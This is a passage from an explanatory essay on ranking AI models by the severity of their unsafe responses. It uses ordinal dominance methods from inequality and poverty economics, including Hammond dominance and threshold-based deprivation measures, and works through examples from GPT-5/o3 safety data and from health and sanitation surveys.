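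An AI grader first labelled each response safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy. A grader without access to the policy then rated harmfulness as negligible, low, moderate or high. The scale combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. For example, "low" means moderate harm that is unlikely to happen, and "moderate" means moderate harm with a non-trivial likelihood. Someone who weighs severity and likelihood differently might order some responses differently, and would then have no need to accept a dominance result based on this scale.

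GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts (those with unclear intent) and 10 points on malicious ones. Its unsafe responses were also milder. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe responses were rated moderate or high in severity (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Those last percentages cover only unsafe responses, so they don't show how often either model gave a dangerous answer. But Yuan and colleagues also found that GPT-5 Thinking was unsafe less often than o3 on the same prompts. Together, the two results mean that its responses with moderate or high harm were at most about a third as common as o3's (14.7 ÷ 42.7 ≈ 0.34). This is a stronger finding than the one in OpenAI's public summary, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, which charts severity among unsafe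 responses and concludes that GPT-5 Thinking "makes less severe mistakes than o3". The paper's appendix charts severity over all responses and reports a shift in the same direction.

In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about level with the refusal-trained model on the others, though it failed slightly more often on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures are probably less severe. If the safe-completion model also gave fewer high-severity responses on these prompts, the two profiles cross. If it gave the same number of responses at each more severe level and only added mild failures, the refusal-trained model dominates on these prompts. Severity among failures would be lower in both cases, so this measure can't distinguish them.

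Human reviewers provided a cleaner comparison, because they rated every response on one scale: unsafe, borderline unsafe, borderline safe or safe. They rated responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. They rated about 15% of o3's responses as unsafe or borderline unsafe, against 10% for GPT-5 Thinking. The share in the unsafe tier alone was half as large for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3.

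That covers two of the three cuts, and the average scores are nearly enough to determine the direction of the third. With ratings scored from 0 for unsafe to 3 for safe, 3 minus the average equals the sum of the three cumulative shares, by summation by parts. The averages were 2.461 for o3 and 2.589 for GPT-5 Thinking, so the sum was 12.8 percentage points lower for GPT-5 Thinking. The middle cut accounts for about 5 of those points. The first cut accounts for at most about 7.5, since o3's plainly unsafe share can't exceed 15% and GPT-5 Thinking's was half of o3's. So GPT-5 Thinking was almost certainly lower at the third cut as well, and therefore dominates o3 on these ratings. The exception would be if rounding hides a small difference and reviewers gave nearly all of o3's unsafe responses the worst rating.

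### When there is no ranking

First-order dominance often fails to rank the models, which is a problem for someone who has to choose one. It leaves three of the six invented pairs undecided. More detailed scales make the problem worse, since every extra tier adds a cut at which the profiles might cross.

Merging tiers is a poor way to rank A and C. If the evaluators combined severe and serious responses into one tier, A and C would tie at the first remaining cut and A would be lower at the other, so A would dominate C. But this would happen only because the merged tier no longer showed that C gives fewer severe responses. Evaluators should fix the tiers before they see the results.

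The method also rules out more than the objection implies. C dominates both B and D, so nobody who accepts the order of the tiers has any reason to pick either over C. That leaves a choice between A and C, even though half the pairs are unranked.

Ranking the remaining pairs requires a further assumption about how much more the worst tiers count, and the gaps at the cuts show how strong that assumption must be. A gave two more severe responses than D and 150 fewer that were minor or worse. By the summation formula, D has the lower average badness only if the step from serious to severe is more than 75 times the step from harmless to minor. The break-even ratio for C and A was only 1.67, so preferring D to A takes a far stronger concern for the worst tier than preferring C to A.

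## Giving priority to the worst tiers

Models A and C cross, so their ranking depends on how much worse a severe response is than a milder one. Hammond dominance ranks many such pairs without exact weights. It assumes that a harmless response has zero weight and that each harmful tier has at least twice the weight of the next milder one. One model dominates another if it does at least as well under every such set of weights and better under some. C is safer than A by this test. Economists developed the method to compare populations and did not apply it to AI responses.

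### Transfers without equal amounts

The idea comes from research on inequality. Economists usually describe a reduction in inequality as a Pigou–Dalton transfer, in which a better-off person loses some amount, a worse-off person gains the same amount, and the gap between them shrinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives an example in which two people's well-being changes from 10 and 2 to 7 and 5. When outcomes are tiers, "the same amount" has no meaning unless we assume that the steps between tiers are equal.

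In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond proposed a principle that drops this requirement. In a *Hammond transfer*, one person moves up from a low category and another moves down from a higher one, but the second person still ends up no lower than the first. The gain and loss can be any size. As Gravel and colleagues point out, a Pigou–Dalton transfer is the special case in which both people move the same number of categories.

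For example, suppose one severe response and one harmless response both become serious. This is a Hammond transfer, even though the first improves by one tier and the second worsens by two. Anyone who approves of the transfer prefers two serious responses to one severe and one harmless.

A second transfer can then move one of the serious responses and another harmless response to minor. The net effect of both transfers is that one response has gone from severe to serious and two have gone from harmless to minor, so one improvement has offset two losses. C's profile differs from A's by six improvements from severe to serious and ten losses from harmless to minor. Hammond transfers can turn A's profile into C's because six such improvements can offset up to twelve such losses. Pigou–Dalton transfers can't, because six improvements of one tier would offset only six losses of one tier.

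### Where the doubling comes from

Keep the tier weights w(1) to w(4), and set the weight of a harmless response, w(4), to 0. Replacing one severe and one harmless response with two serious ones must not increase total badness, so

w(1) ≥ 2w(2).

The same reasoning one tier down gives w(2) ≥ 2w(3). These two conditions are enough to ensure that no Hammond transfer raises total badness. A response that improves from a harmful tier loses at least half its badness, so the reduction is at least as large as the badness that remains. The other response ends up no worse than the first, so its badness increases by at most that remaining amount, and therefore by no more than the reduction.

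To test all such weights at once, Gravel and colleagues use what they call the *H-curve*. It starts with the share of responses in the worst tier, and at each later tier it doubles the previous total and adds the new share:

H(1) = p(1)

H(i) = 2H(i − 1) + p(i).

Model A has Hammond dominance over model B if A's H-curve is no higher than B's at any cut and lower at one or more. Their main theorem shows that this is equivalent to each of two other conditions. One is that a series of Hammond transfers and simple improvements could turn B's profile into A's. The other is that A's average badness is no higher than B's under any weights that satisfy the doubling rule. They call such weights "strongly concave" when expressed as benefits instead of badness, meaning that moving up one category is worth at least as much as all the remaining moves above it combined.

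The algebra is short. Since p(i) = H(i) − 2H(i − 1), with H(0) = 0, a model's average badness is

H(1)[w(1) − 2w(2)] + H(2)[w(2) − 2w(3)] + H(3)w(3).

Under the doubling rule neither bracket is negative, so a model whose H-curve is nowhere higher than another's can't have the higher average. Conversely, a model whose curve is higher at any point has the higher average under some permitted weights, because each point is itself an average under permitted weights. H(3) gives severe, serious and minor responses weights of 4, 2 and 1, H(2) gives them 2, 1 and 0, and H(1) counts only severe responses.

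The weights of 10, 3 and 1 used earlier satisfy the rule. They make the brackets 10 − 6 = 4 and 3 − 2 = 1, so C's badness per 1,000 responses is 4 × 4 + 54 + 268 = 338. A's badness is 4 × 10 + 60 + 270 = 370. These match the averages of 0.338 and 0.370 per response calculated directly from the tiers.

### The four models

The table shows the H-curves per 1,000 responses, next to the sums used to test for second-order dominance on equally spaced tiers. Those sums are running totals of the cumulative counts. For A, the cumulative counts of 10, 50 and 200 give running totals of 10, 60 and 260.

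| Model | H-curve | Equally spaced second-order sums |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 60, 270 | 10, 60, 260 |
| B | 20, 100, 370 | 20, 100, 350 |
| C | 4, 54, 268 | 4, 54, 264 |
| D | 8, 58, 416 | 8, 58, 408 |

C has the lower H-curve at all three cuts, so it dominates A. The second-order test doesn't rank them, because C is lower at the first two cuts but higher at the third (264 against 260). The two tests give the same figures at the first two cuts and differ at the third, where the H-curve's doubling counts a severe response as 4 and the second-order test's equal spacing counts it as 3. *Stochastic Dominance on Unidimensional Grids* (Fishburn and Lavalle, 1995) confirms that on evenly spaced points the second-order test's running sums give the same ranking as the usual definition for continuous scores. The second-order test is therefore the one used in finance, and it still assumes equal spacing.

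First-order dominance always implies Hammond dominance, so A and C still dominate B, and C still dominates D. C now dominates all three other models, so it is the best choice for anyone who accepts the doubling rule. D remains unranked against A and B because it gave fewer severe responses than either but has the highest total at the third cut.

However, C leads A by only 2 per 1,000 at the third cut. With 1,000 responses from each model, sampling error would typically shift each of those totals by nearly 20. The invented counts illustrate how the method works when the shares are known, but a real evaluation with the same counts would not establish that C dominates A.

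### Adding tiers changes the ranking

The doubling rule applies once per tier, so the result depends on how many tiers the rubric has. Suppose the rubric gains five new tiers between severe and serious, and no response from any model falls in them. The H-curve doubles at each empty tier, so by the fifth, D's total rises from 8 to 256 and A's from 10 to 320. The totals for D and A are then 554 and 680 at the serious tier, and 1,408 and 1,510 at the minor tier. D now dominates A, although no response has changed.

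The claim about weights has changed. With the original tiers, a severe response had to count at least twice as much as a serious one, and now it must count at least 64 times as much. Four empty tiers would not have been enough to rank D above A.

The position of the new tiers also matters. Adding five empty tiers between minor and harmless would leave A and D unranked, because the totals at the three original cuts would stay the same. Denuit, Lefèvre and Utev (1999) found in *Stochastic Orderings of Convex/Concave-Type on an Arbitrary Grid* that the location of an added point is also crucial in a related family of orderings.

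Gravel and colleagues worked out the effect of repeatedly halving every gap between categories. Each halving can add rankings but never removes one, and the criterion eventually becomes *leximin*. Under this rule, the population with fewer members in the worst category ranks higher, and the next-worst category matters only if there is a tie. For the invented models, one round of halving makes D dominate B, and a second makes D dominate A. All six pairs are then ranked, and the models fall in the order C, D, A, B, which is the order of their severe counts.

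Leximin is an extreme rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pill that could either stop one person's headaches from getting slightly worse or cure a group of people of a serious chronic illness. If the person with headaches has the same illness, and is therefore slightly worse off than the group, leximin requires giving that person the pill, however large the group is. It would also rank a model that gave 1,000 serious responses above one that gave a single severe response and 999 harmless ones. Hammond dominance on four tiers does not rank these two models, because the first is lower at the first cut and far higher at the second (1,000 against 2).

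But Hammond dominance never contradicts leximin. A model with more severe responses can't dominate a model with fewer, however well it does in the other tiers, because it would do worse at H(1), where only severe responses count.

Hammond dominance moves closer to leximin as the scale gets longer, as a study of life satisfaction in 29 countries illustrates. Gravel and colleagues used answers on a ladder from 0 to 10. First-order dominance ranked 148 of the 406 pairs of countries (36%), while Hammond dominance ranked 329 (81%). First-order dominance ranked Indonesia above only Bangladesh and Egypt, but Hammond dominance ranked it above every country except Mexico. Indonesia ranked above even Brazil, where the average answer was higher (7.31 against 6.69) and 29% of people chose 9 or 10, compared with 4% in Indonesia. But about 1% of Brazilians chose 0, and almost no Indonesians did.

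On an 11-step ladder, the doubling rule makes the bottom step at least 512 times as bad as the second-highest. The large increase in ranked pairs is therefore less impressive than it looks, because much of it may come from very heavy weights on a few unhappy respondents. On a safety rubric with ten tiers, nine of them harmful, the rule would make the worst tier count at least 256 times as much as the mildest harmful one.

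### Higher orders of dominance

Another way to rank more pairs is to keep taking running sums. Third-order dominance adds up the second-order sums, fourth-order dominance adds up the third-order sums, and so on. Each order further restricts how the weights may change from tier to tier.

The number of tiers limits how high an order of stochastic dominance an analyst can use. Anderson and Leo (2021) show in *On Extending Stochastic Dominance Comparisons to Ordinal Variables and Generalizing Hammond Dominance* that a scale with J categories supports no order above J − 1, because there are only J − 1 steps between categories to restrict. Four tiers therefore allow three orders. Their companion paper, *Sufficient Conditions for jth Order Stochastic Dominance for Discrete Cardinal Variables* (Anderson and Leo, 2021), gives blood pressure, body-mass index and self-reported health as examples of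 scales with only four or five categories, where an analyst quickly runs out of higher orders.

None of the three orders ranks C above A. Equally spaced weights satisfy the restrictions at every order, and under equal spacing A has the lower average badness. (The second-order condition in both papers contains a slip. At the last cut it uses the cumulative share, where repeating the summation by parts gives the running sum. A and C are unranked either way.)

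Anderson and Leo get past the limit by extending Hammond dominance instead. They compare models using the weights that repeated summing produces at order J and above, which are steep enough to satisfy the doubling rule. With four tiers, the first such test weights severe, serious and minor responses at 10, 4 and 1 at the last cut. The order can then increase indefinitely.

For the invented models, D dominates A once the order reaches 13, where the weights are 91, 13 and 1. Raising the order therefore has much the same effect as adding empty tiers. An evaluator who keeps raising it until a ranking appears will favour whichever model gave fewer severe responses, so evaluators need to fix the order in advance and justify it like any other choice of weights.

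Putting heavier weights on the worst tiers also makes results noisier. Anderson and Leo compared self-reported health in China across 20 groups, divided by sex, coastal or inland area, and survey year (five between 2008 and 2017). Nearly all the rankings they established at the 10% significance level were first-order. Their Hammond test left more pairs unranked, even though first-order dominance in the true shares guarantees Hammond dominance. The steeper weights increased the variance of the estimates, and Anderson and Leo would have had to relax the significance level to between 15% and 20% to get a similar set of rankings. Safety evaluations are likely to have this problem too, because the tier with the most weight usually has the fewest responses.

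### Equity between people and harm from responses

Hammond's principle is about fairness between people. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) starts from comparisons of how well off different people are. It shows that if choices affecting only two people are always equitable in a certain sense, then under some further conditions all social choices must be too. One of the senses he considers leads to leximin. The principle's moral appeal comes from the worse-off person's claim to help.

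No such claim applies to a severe response, and the person it harms may have been well off beforehand. The same user may also receive both the severe response and the harmless ones, in which case the question of fairness between people does not arise.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012) argue in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* that it matters morally whether a possible gain and a possible loss fall to the same person or to different people. They imagine Albert, a child with poor eyesight who has a 50% chance of gaining full sight and a 50% chance of losing some of the sight he has. A stranger who could prevent this gamble may be able to justify allowing it for Albert's own sake. The stranger couldn't justify it that way if Albert faced only the possible loss and the possible gain went to another child, Bob. A risk profile doesn't show whether a model's good and bad responses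 go to the same users or to different ones, so it can't show which kind of trade-off is at stake.

Philosophers disagree about whether to give priority to people who are worse off. In *In Defence of the Priority View*, Porter (2012) replies to a related argument that such priority is a plausible way to take account of the separateness of persons. But this priority goes to people with low well-being, so even if Porter is right, that would not by itself justify giving extra weight to a model's severe response.

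Attitudes to risk offer a more promising reason to give the worst tiers extra weight, since a user doesn't know in advance which response a model will give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lara Buchak's argument that people who don't know which member of a population they will be should give more weight to the possibility of a bad outcome. Similar caution could apply to a model's responses, but it wouldn't specifically justify a factor of two. Buchak's argument also starts from well-being numbers whose differences are already meaningful.

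The doubling rule is better defended as the claim that a response in each tier does, on average, at least twice as much harm as one in the next milder tier. If that is true, C does less total harm than A, and we can prefer it without a theory of equity. With four tiers, evaluators can check the claim by asking whether two serious responses are better than one severe and one harmless, and whether two minor responses are better than one serious and one harmless. If severe means a death, serious means a short stay in hospital and minor means a brief inconvenience, nearly everyone will say yes to both.

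Other definitions need more evidence. The payments agent described earlier has harmful tiers divided at losses of £1,000 and £100,000. These boundaries alone don't support the rule, because serious losses could average £80,000 and severe ones £120,000. The rule holds if serious losses average no more than £50,000 and minor ones no more than £500. Showing this takes much less evidence than an average score requires, because nobody has to estimate how far severe losses exceed £100,000.

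Tiers defined in words can break the doubling rule in less obvious ways. In the rubric from *Safe for Whom?*, complete financial ruin is in the same tier as death, two tiers above major debt. The rule implies that a response in the higher tier does at least four times the harm of one in the lower. That is easy to accept for a death, but complete ruin may not be four times as bad as a very large debt. Whether the rule holds then depends on which harms a model causes, so it may hold for one of the models being compared and not for another.

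Some scales hardly support the claim. Degrees of rudeness are again a doubtful case. If the tiers record whether a model refused, partly complied or fully complied with a request for weapon instructions, a partial answer might be useless, or it might supply the only step the user was missing. In such cases C still dominates A under the assumed weights, but nobody has a reason to accept those weights.

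The algebra also works for factors other than two. If each tier counts at least r times as much as the next milder one, the test uses rH(i − 1) instead of 2H(i − 1). Setting r to 1 gives first-order dominance, and setting it to 2 gives Hammond dominance. *Prioritarian evaluation of well-being with an ordinal variable* (Seth and Yalonetzky, 2020) derives tests for other degrees of priority. C dominates A once r reaches about 1.9, but D doesn't dominate A until r reaches about 9.2. Someone who thinks each tier is ten times as bad as the next milder one should therefore choose D over A, while someone who is confident only of a factor of two has no basis yet for choosing between them.

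## Acceptability thresholds and ordinal poverty measures

Hammond dominance doesn't rank model A against model D, because D gave two fewer severe responses but 150 more minor ones. An evaluator could settle the comparison by deciding that minor responses are acceptable and not counting them, in which case D ranks as less risky. Economists make the same kind of decision when they draw a poverty line and measure poverty only among people below it.

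An *acceptability threshold* is the mildest tier that still counts as a failure, and the *failure rate* is the share of responses in that tier or a worse one. Economists call the corresponding share of people in poverty the headcount ratio. For the responses that Hu and colleagues labelled, the failure rate ranges from 0.6% to 11.3%, depending on the threshold.

### One line or many

People rarely agree on where to draw a poverty line. At a 1920 inquiry into dock workers' pay, the statistician Arthur Bowley gave evidence for the employers and set out a minimum basket of food. The union leader Ernest Bevin bought the food, brought a few scraps of bacon, fish and bread into court on a plate, and asked Bowley whether this was enough breakfast for a man who had to carry heavy bags of grain all day. Atkinson (1987) retells the story in *On the Measurement of Poverty* and proposes making progress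 without settling the dispute, by checking whether a comparison comes out the same for every line that people might defend.

Economists call the resulting ranking a *poverty ordering*. *Poverty orderings and welfare dominance* (1988), by the economists James Foster and Anthony Shorrocks, shows that if the line can be anywhere, the ordering by headcount is the same as first-order dominance. (The ordering by how far incomes fall short of the line matches second-order dominance, which on tiers again requires equal spacing.)

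Atkinson found an example of each outcome in American data. He plotted the share of people below each income level, up to one and a half times the official poverty line. The share was higher in 1982 than in 1979 at every level plotted, so poverty had risen whichever of those levels one used as the poverty line. The curves for 1974 and 1979 cross at the official line, so the official poverty rate was the same in both years, but a larger share of people fell below the lower lines in 1979.

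People who agree on the poverty line can still disagree about how much more weight to give people far below it. Atkinson considered a broad class of poverty measures and found that they all rank one distribution as having no more poverty than another only if its cumulative share of people is no higher at any income up to the top of the range of possible lines. This holds even when everyone accepts a single line, because the class includes measures that give almost no weight to people just below it, so that the comparison depends on those further down.

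For tiers, this means evaluators don't have to agree on one threshold. They only have to agree on the mildest threshold that anyone could reasonably defend, then compare the models' cumulative shares at that threshold and at every more severe one. If one model does at least as well as the other at all of them, choosing a different threshold from that range can't reverse the result.

### Counting severity among failures

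A failure rate treats all failures alike, which creates a bad incentive. Suppose responses rated minor or worse count as failures, and A's developer wants to lower its failure rate of 20%. Turning all 10 severe responses into serious ones would leave the rate unchanged. Turning 10 minor responses into harmless ones, which may be much easier, would cut it to 19%. Silber and Yalonetzky (2021), in *Measuring welfare, inequality and poverty with ordinal variables*, describe the same problem in government, where a policymaker who has to reduce the poverty headcount may concentrate on the least poor.

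Seth and Yalonetzky (2021), in *Assessing deprivation with an ordinal variable*, study measures that avoid this. If tier k is the threshold, the measures have the form

P = p(1)w(1) + p(2)w(2) + … + p(k)w(k).

The worst tier has a weight of 1, each milder failing tier has a smaller positive weight, and tiers beyond the threshold have a weight of 0. P is 0 if the model never fails and 1 if every response is in the worst tier. Seth and Yalonetzky wrote about people, so applying the measures to AI responses extends their work.

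If one model first-order dominates another over the cuts up to the threshold, it has a lower P for every set of weights in this class. The table shows the results of this test for the four invented models.

| Threshold | Failure rates: A, B, C, D | Order by failure rate | Order for all weights in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1%, 2%, 0.4%, 0.8% | C, D, A, B | C, D, A, B |
| Serious | 5%, 8%, 5%, 5% | A, C and D tie, then B | C, D, A, B |
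| Minor | 20%, 25%, 21%, 35% | A, C, B, D | A above B; C above B and D; other pairs unranked |

With the threshold at serious, summation by parts gives P = F(1)[1 − w(2)] + F(2)w(2). Models A, C and D have the same F(2), so their order depends on their severe counts, which are 4 for C, 8 for D and 10 for A. Model B is worst on both terms. In a real test, chance could easily produce differences that small.

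### Whether the axioms suit AI responses

Seth and Yalonetzky derive the formula from axioms, which are conditions that a measure should satisfy. The working-paper version lists six.

*Anonymity*, which Gravel and colleagues also assume, means that it doesn't matter which individual is in which category. Under the *population principle*, copying everyone the same number of times doesn't change the score. Together, these assumptions make the score depend only on the share of individuals in each category. That is enough to compare risk per response, but an estimate of total harm also needs the number of responses, because a model that gives ten times as many responses with the same profile does about ten times as much damage.

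*Ordinal monotonicity* requires the score to fall whenever a failing response moves to a milder tier. It is hard to object to for AI responses, and the failure rate violates it whenever two or more tiers count as failures. *Single-category deprivation* requires that, if only the worst tier counts as a failure, the score equal the share of responses in that tier. This just fixes the units. (The proof also relies on it to set the scale from 0 to 1 when several tiers fail, where the axiom doesn't strictly apply. The gap is harmless, because rescaling all the weights never changes a ranking.)

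The formula above follows mainly from *subgroup decomposability*. This property requires that, however the population is divided into groups, the overall score equals the average of the groups' scores, weighted by group size. If each tier is a group, the overall score must be the sum of the tiers' shares, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

This axiom is useful because evaluators choose the mix of prompts. Suppose a model scores 0.20 on medical prompts and 0.05 on coding prompts. A test with equal numbers of each gives 0.125, but a company that expects only a tenth of its prompts to be medical can recalculate the score as 0.065 without rerunning the test. But the axiom excludes any measure in which the badness of one failure depends on how many others there are, such as a measure that counts repeated failures as doing extra damage to public trust. Atkinson's class has a similar restriction,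 which excludes a well-known poverty index by Amartya Sen.

The remaining axiom, *focus*, requires that changes among people who aren't poor have no effect on the score. It is the most contentious of the six when applied to AI responses. With the threshold at serious, D would still rank above A even if it had given 950 minor responses instead of 300.

### Degrees of priority

Monotonicity requires a severe response to count for more than a serious one, but doesn't specify how much more. Seth and Yalonetzky add degrees of priority for worse failures. Suppose a developer can improve either the worse or the milder of two failures. At degree 1, improving the worse failure by one tier has to reduce the score by more than improving the milder one by one tier. At degree 2, it has to reduce the score by more than improving the milder one by up to two tiers. At the greatest degree, it has to reduce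 the score by more than any improvement in the milder failure, even one that makes it harmless.

With three failing tiers, degree 1 requires

w(1) − w(2) > w(2) − w(3) and w(2) > 2w(3).

The second condition arises because a response that moves past the threshold loses all its remaining weight. The greatest degree requires every failing tier to count more than twice as much as the next milder one. This is a stricter version of the doubling rule from Hammond dominance, where exactly twice as much is also enough.

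This argument for the doubling rule fits AI responses better than Hammond's appeal to fairness between people. Seth and Yalonetzky compare two improvements, so nobody has to lose anything, and developers face a similar choice when they decide which failures to fix first. Whether developers should accept the rule still depends on how much harm the responses in each tier do.

An evaluator can compare two models under every set of weights permitted at a given degree by computing only k scores for each model. The first score uses the flattest permitted weights that count only the worst tier, the second uses the flattest that count only the worst two, and so on up to the threshold. Every other permitted set of weights is a mixture of these k sets. So if one model scores no higher than another on all k and lower on at least one, it scores lower under every permitted set.

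The table shows how the degrees differ by listing the flattest weights for five failing tiers, scaled so that the mildest tier counts as 1.

| Degree of priority | Flattest weights, from worst tier to mildest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 12, 7, 4, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 15, 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| 4 (greatest) | 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 |

Most of the change comes between degrees 1 and 2. Someone who accepts degree 2 on this scale has already accepted something close to the doubling rule.

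If the threshold is minor, the invented models have three failing tiers and there are only two degrees of priority. Degree 1 gives the same results as the equally spaced second-order sums, and degree 2 gives the same results as Hammond dominance. If the threshold is serious, the models are already completely ordered, so the degree of priority makes no difference.

### Weights based on rank

Many users will want a single score for each model. Hatzimasoura and Bennett (2011), in *Poverty Measurement with Ordinal Data*, proposed weights that depend on a category's rank among those at or below the poverty line:

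w(s) = [(k − s + 1)/k]^t.

Setting t to 0 gives the failure rate, and raising t shifts weight towards the worst tiers. With three failing tiers, the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3 when t is 1, and 1, 4/9 and 1/9 when t is 2.

| t | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0867 | 0.1167 | 0.0880 | 0.1360 | A, C, B, D |
| 2 | 0.0444 | 0.0656 | 0.0422 | 0.0600 | C, A, D, B |

C overtakes A once t passes about 1.29, and D overtakes A at about 4.1.

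Renumbering the tiers can't change these scores, because the formula uses only ranks, but it still imposes a spacing between tiers. When t is 1, the steps are equal, and the scores for A and C are the average severities from earlier, 0.260 and 0.264, divided by three. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* more helpfully interprets such a score as the average of the headcounts at the different poverty lines. A's failure rates at the three thresholds are 1%, 5% and 20%, which average to its score of 8.67%.

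The formula also makes the weights depend on the threshold. When t is 1, a serious response has a weight of 1/2 if the threshold is set at serious and 2/3 if it is set at minor, although the response does the same harm in both cases. Setting t to 2 satisfies the doubling rule with three failing tiers but not with four. Yalonetzky (2012) showed in *Poverty measurement with ordinal variables* that a much wider class of weights has the same desirable properties, so the restriction is unnecessary.

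British health data show that the choice of line and weights can both affect the measured trend. Brzezinski (2014), in *Accounting for trends in health poverty*, applied these measures to a household survey in which adults rated their health as excellent, good, fair, poor or very poor. With the line at "fair", the headcount rose from 26.9% in 1991 to 31.9% in 2008, and the scores for t = 1 and t = 2 also rose significantly. With the line at "poor", the headcount rose from 8.3% to 9.4%, but the increase at t = 1 was within sampling error and the score at t = 2 was almost unchanged (0.0361 and 0.0362). More people reported poor health, but the share reporting very poor health fell from 2.1% to 1.7%.

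Because of that fall, the 1991 and 2008 profiles cross. Brzezinski's three measures agree when the line is at "fair", but some others in the wider class disagree with them. A measure with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.02, for instance, would show a slight improvement. An evaluator who finds that a few sets of weights agree therefore hasn't shown that the whole class does.

Brzezinski also used decomposability to look for causes. When he grouped people by employment status, worsening health within the groups accounted for 90% of the rise in the t = 2 score with the line at "fair", and changes in the groups' sizes accounted for the other 10%. If two versions of a model were tested on different mixes of prompts, evaluators could use the same calculation to separate changes in the model from changes in the prompt mix.

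### Sanitation in Bangladesh

Seth and Yalonetzky tested their measures on sanitation in Bangladesh, using national surveys that covered 50,215 people in 2007, 79,483 in 2011 and 77,680 in 2014. They sorted people into five categories. The worst was open defecation, followed by unimproved facilities such as pit latrines without a slab. Next came "limited" facilities, which were acceptable but shared between households, and then "basic unsafe" ones, which were private but didn't dispose of waste safely. They counted everyone below the best category, "improved", as deprived.

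Nationally, the share of people who were deprived fell from 71.5% in 2007 to 63.4% in 2011 and 52.2% in 2014, and open defecation fell from 7.5% to 4.2% and then 3.3%. The trend in Sylhet was different. The table gives percentages of its population and then scores out of 100, with the weights for the four deprived categories in brackets.

| Sylhet | 2007 | 2011 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open defecation | 2.1 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
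| Unimproved | 57.2 | 34.3 | 23.0 |
| Limited | 10.1 | 17.7 | 22.3 |
| Basic unsafe | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Improved | 30.1 | 35.4 | 45.0 |
| Headcount ratio | 69.9 | 64.6 | 55.0 |
| Equal steps (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25) | 50.1 | 47.1 | 37.9 |
| Squared weights (1, 0.56, 0.25, 0.06) | 36.8 | 36.2 | 27.9 |
| Greatest priority (1, 0.4, 0.15, 0.05) | 26.5 | 28.9 | 21.9 |

The improvement between 2007 and 2011 shrinks as the weights shift towards the worst category, and the last set of weights turns it into a deterioration. That final rise, from 26.5 to 28.9, is small enough to be sampling error. The rise in open defecation is not. (The paper's introduction puts the 2011 headcount at nearly 63%, but its tables give 64.6%.)

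The doubling rule doesn't settle whether Sylhet's sanitation got worse. If we look only at the two worst categories and count open defecation twice as much as unimproved facilities, 2011 looks slightly better (a total of 59.3 against 61.4). If we count it three times as much, 2011 looks clearly worse (71.8 against 63.5).

The weights also affect comparisons between places. In 2011 the headcount was higher in Dhaka (68.4%) than in Sylhet (64.6%), but all three scores that account for severity were higher in Sylhet.

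Seth and Yalonetzky then checked whether each fall in deprivation held for every measure in a class, making 14 comparisons across the country and its six provinces over both periods. The national fall held for all weights at the 1% significance level from 2007 to 2011 and at the 10% level from 2011 to 2014. Sylhet failed the test in the first period, as expected, and passed at the 10% level in the second.

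They repeated the tests for the weights with degree 1 priority and for those with the greatest priority. These stronger assumptions didn't change the results in any of the 14 cases. On the 11-step ladder of life satisfaction, by contrast, the doubling rule more than doubled the number of ranked pairs. The rule can have less effect on a scale with only four deprived categories.

Mukhopadhaya and Silber (2022), in *On the measurement of health poverty in the case of ordinal variables*, applied the same measures and tests to self-assessed health in 29 European countries. They presented the 2018 rankings as Hasse diagrams, which are drawings of a partial order in which a downward path connects two items only if one ranks above the other. Evaluators comparing a dozen models could use the same format instead of forcing them into a single ranking.

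### Arbitrary thresholds and mild harm

The obvious objection to a threshold is that someone has to choose it. According to *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, any cutoff is "bound to be arbitrary", and others could be equally justified. Developers also have an interest in the choice. A's developer would prefer a threshold at minor, where A has the lowest failure rate, and D's developer would prefer one at serious.

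A deeper version of the objection, which Atkinson takes from the economist Watts, is that people don't suddenly acquire or lose the hardships of poverty when their income crosses a line. Atkinson replies that some people see a minimum income as a basic right, and for them the line marks a real difference. AI safety has cases of both kinds. Rudeness varies by degree with no clear boundary, but a response that supplies working instructions for a nerve agent breaks a rule that many people regard as absolute, so a threshold there needs little defence.

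Testing every threshold in a range answers much of this objection. For the invented models, evaluators don't have to choose between severe and serious, because both thresholds give the order C, D, A, B. Including minor in the range removes some of those rankings, but C still ranks above B and D at every threshold. Evaluators then disagree only about the mild end of the range, which they can debate directly.

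For A and D, the argument is about the focus axiom. Setting the threshold at serious is the limiting case in which the weight of a minor response shrinks to zero. When minor responses count, D scores lower than A only if the step from serious to severe is more than 75 times the step from harmless to minor, as shown earlier.

Ignoring minor responses is easy to accept if "severe" means a death and "minor" means a brief inconvenience. But it is a mistake if minor responses include bad advice that costs someone a week's wages and severe ones include those that cost someone a few months' pay. In that case, the threshold should be at "minor".

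## Binary outcomes and repeated sampling

Many evaluations set one acceptability threshold and record only whether each response passes or fails. First-order dominance then means having the lower failure rate, and the other dominance criteria described so far reduce to the same comparison.

### Why two categories leave one number

Let p be the failure rate. The second-order sums, the H-curve and the ordinal poverty measures all start from the share of responses in the worst tier. With only one harmful tier, they add nothing to that share, so each equals p. Average badness also ranks models by p, under any weights that count a failure as worse than a pass. Two profiles can't cross when there is only one cut, so every pair of models is either ranked or tied.

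This makes binary results easy to use, but it means that aversion to severe outcomes can't affect the comparison. The doubling rule compares one harmful tier with the next, and binary results have only one. With the threshold at serious, models A and C tie, although A gave more severe responses. Looking only at the worst cases can hide even a difference in failure rates. If one model fails on 6% of prompts and another on 30%, the worst 5% of each model's responses are all failures, so a tail average over them is the same for both models.

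### Equal error rates, different errors

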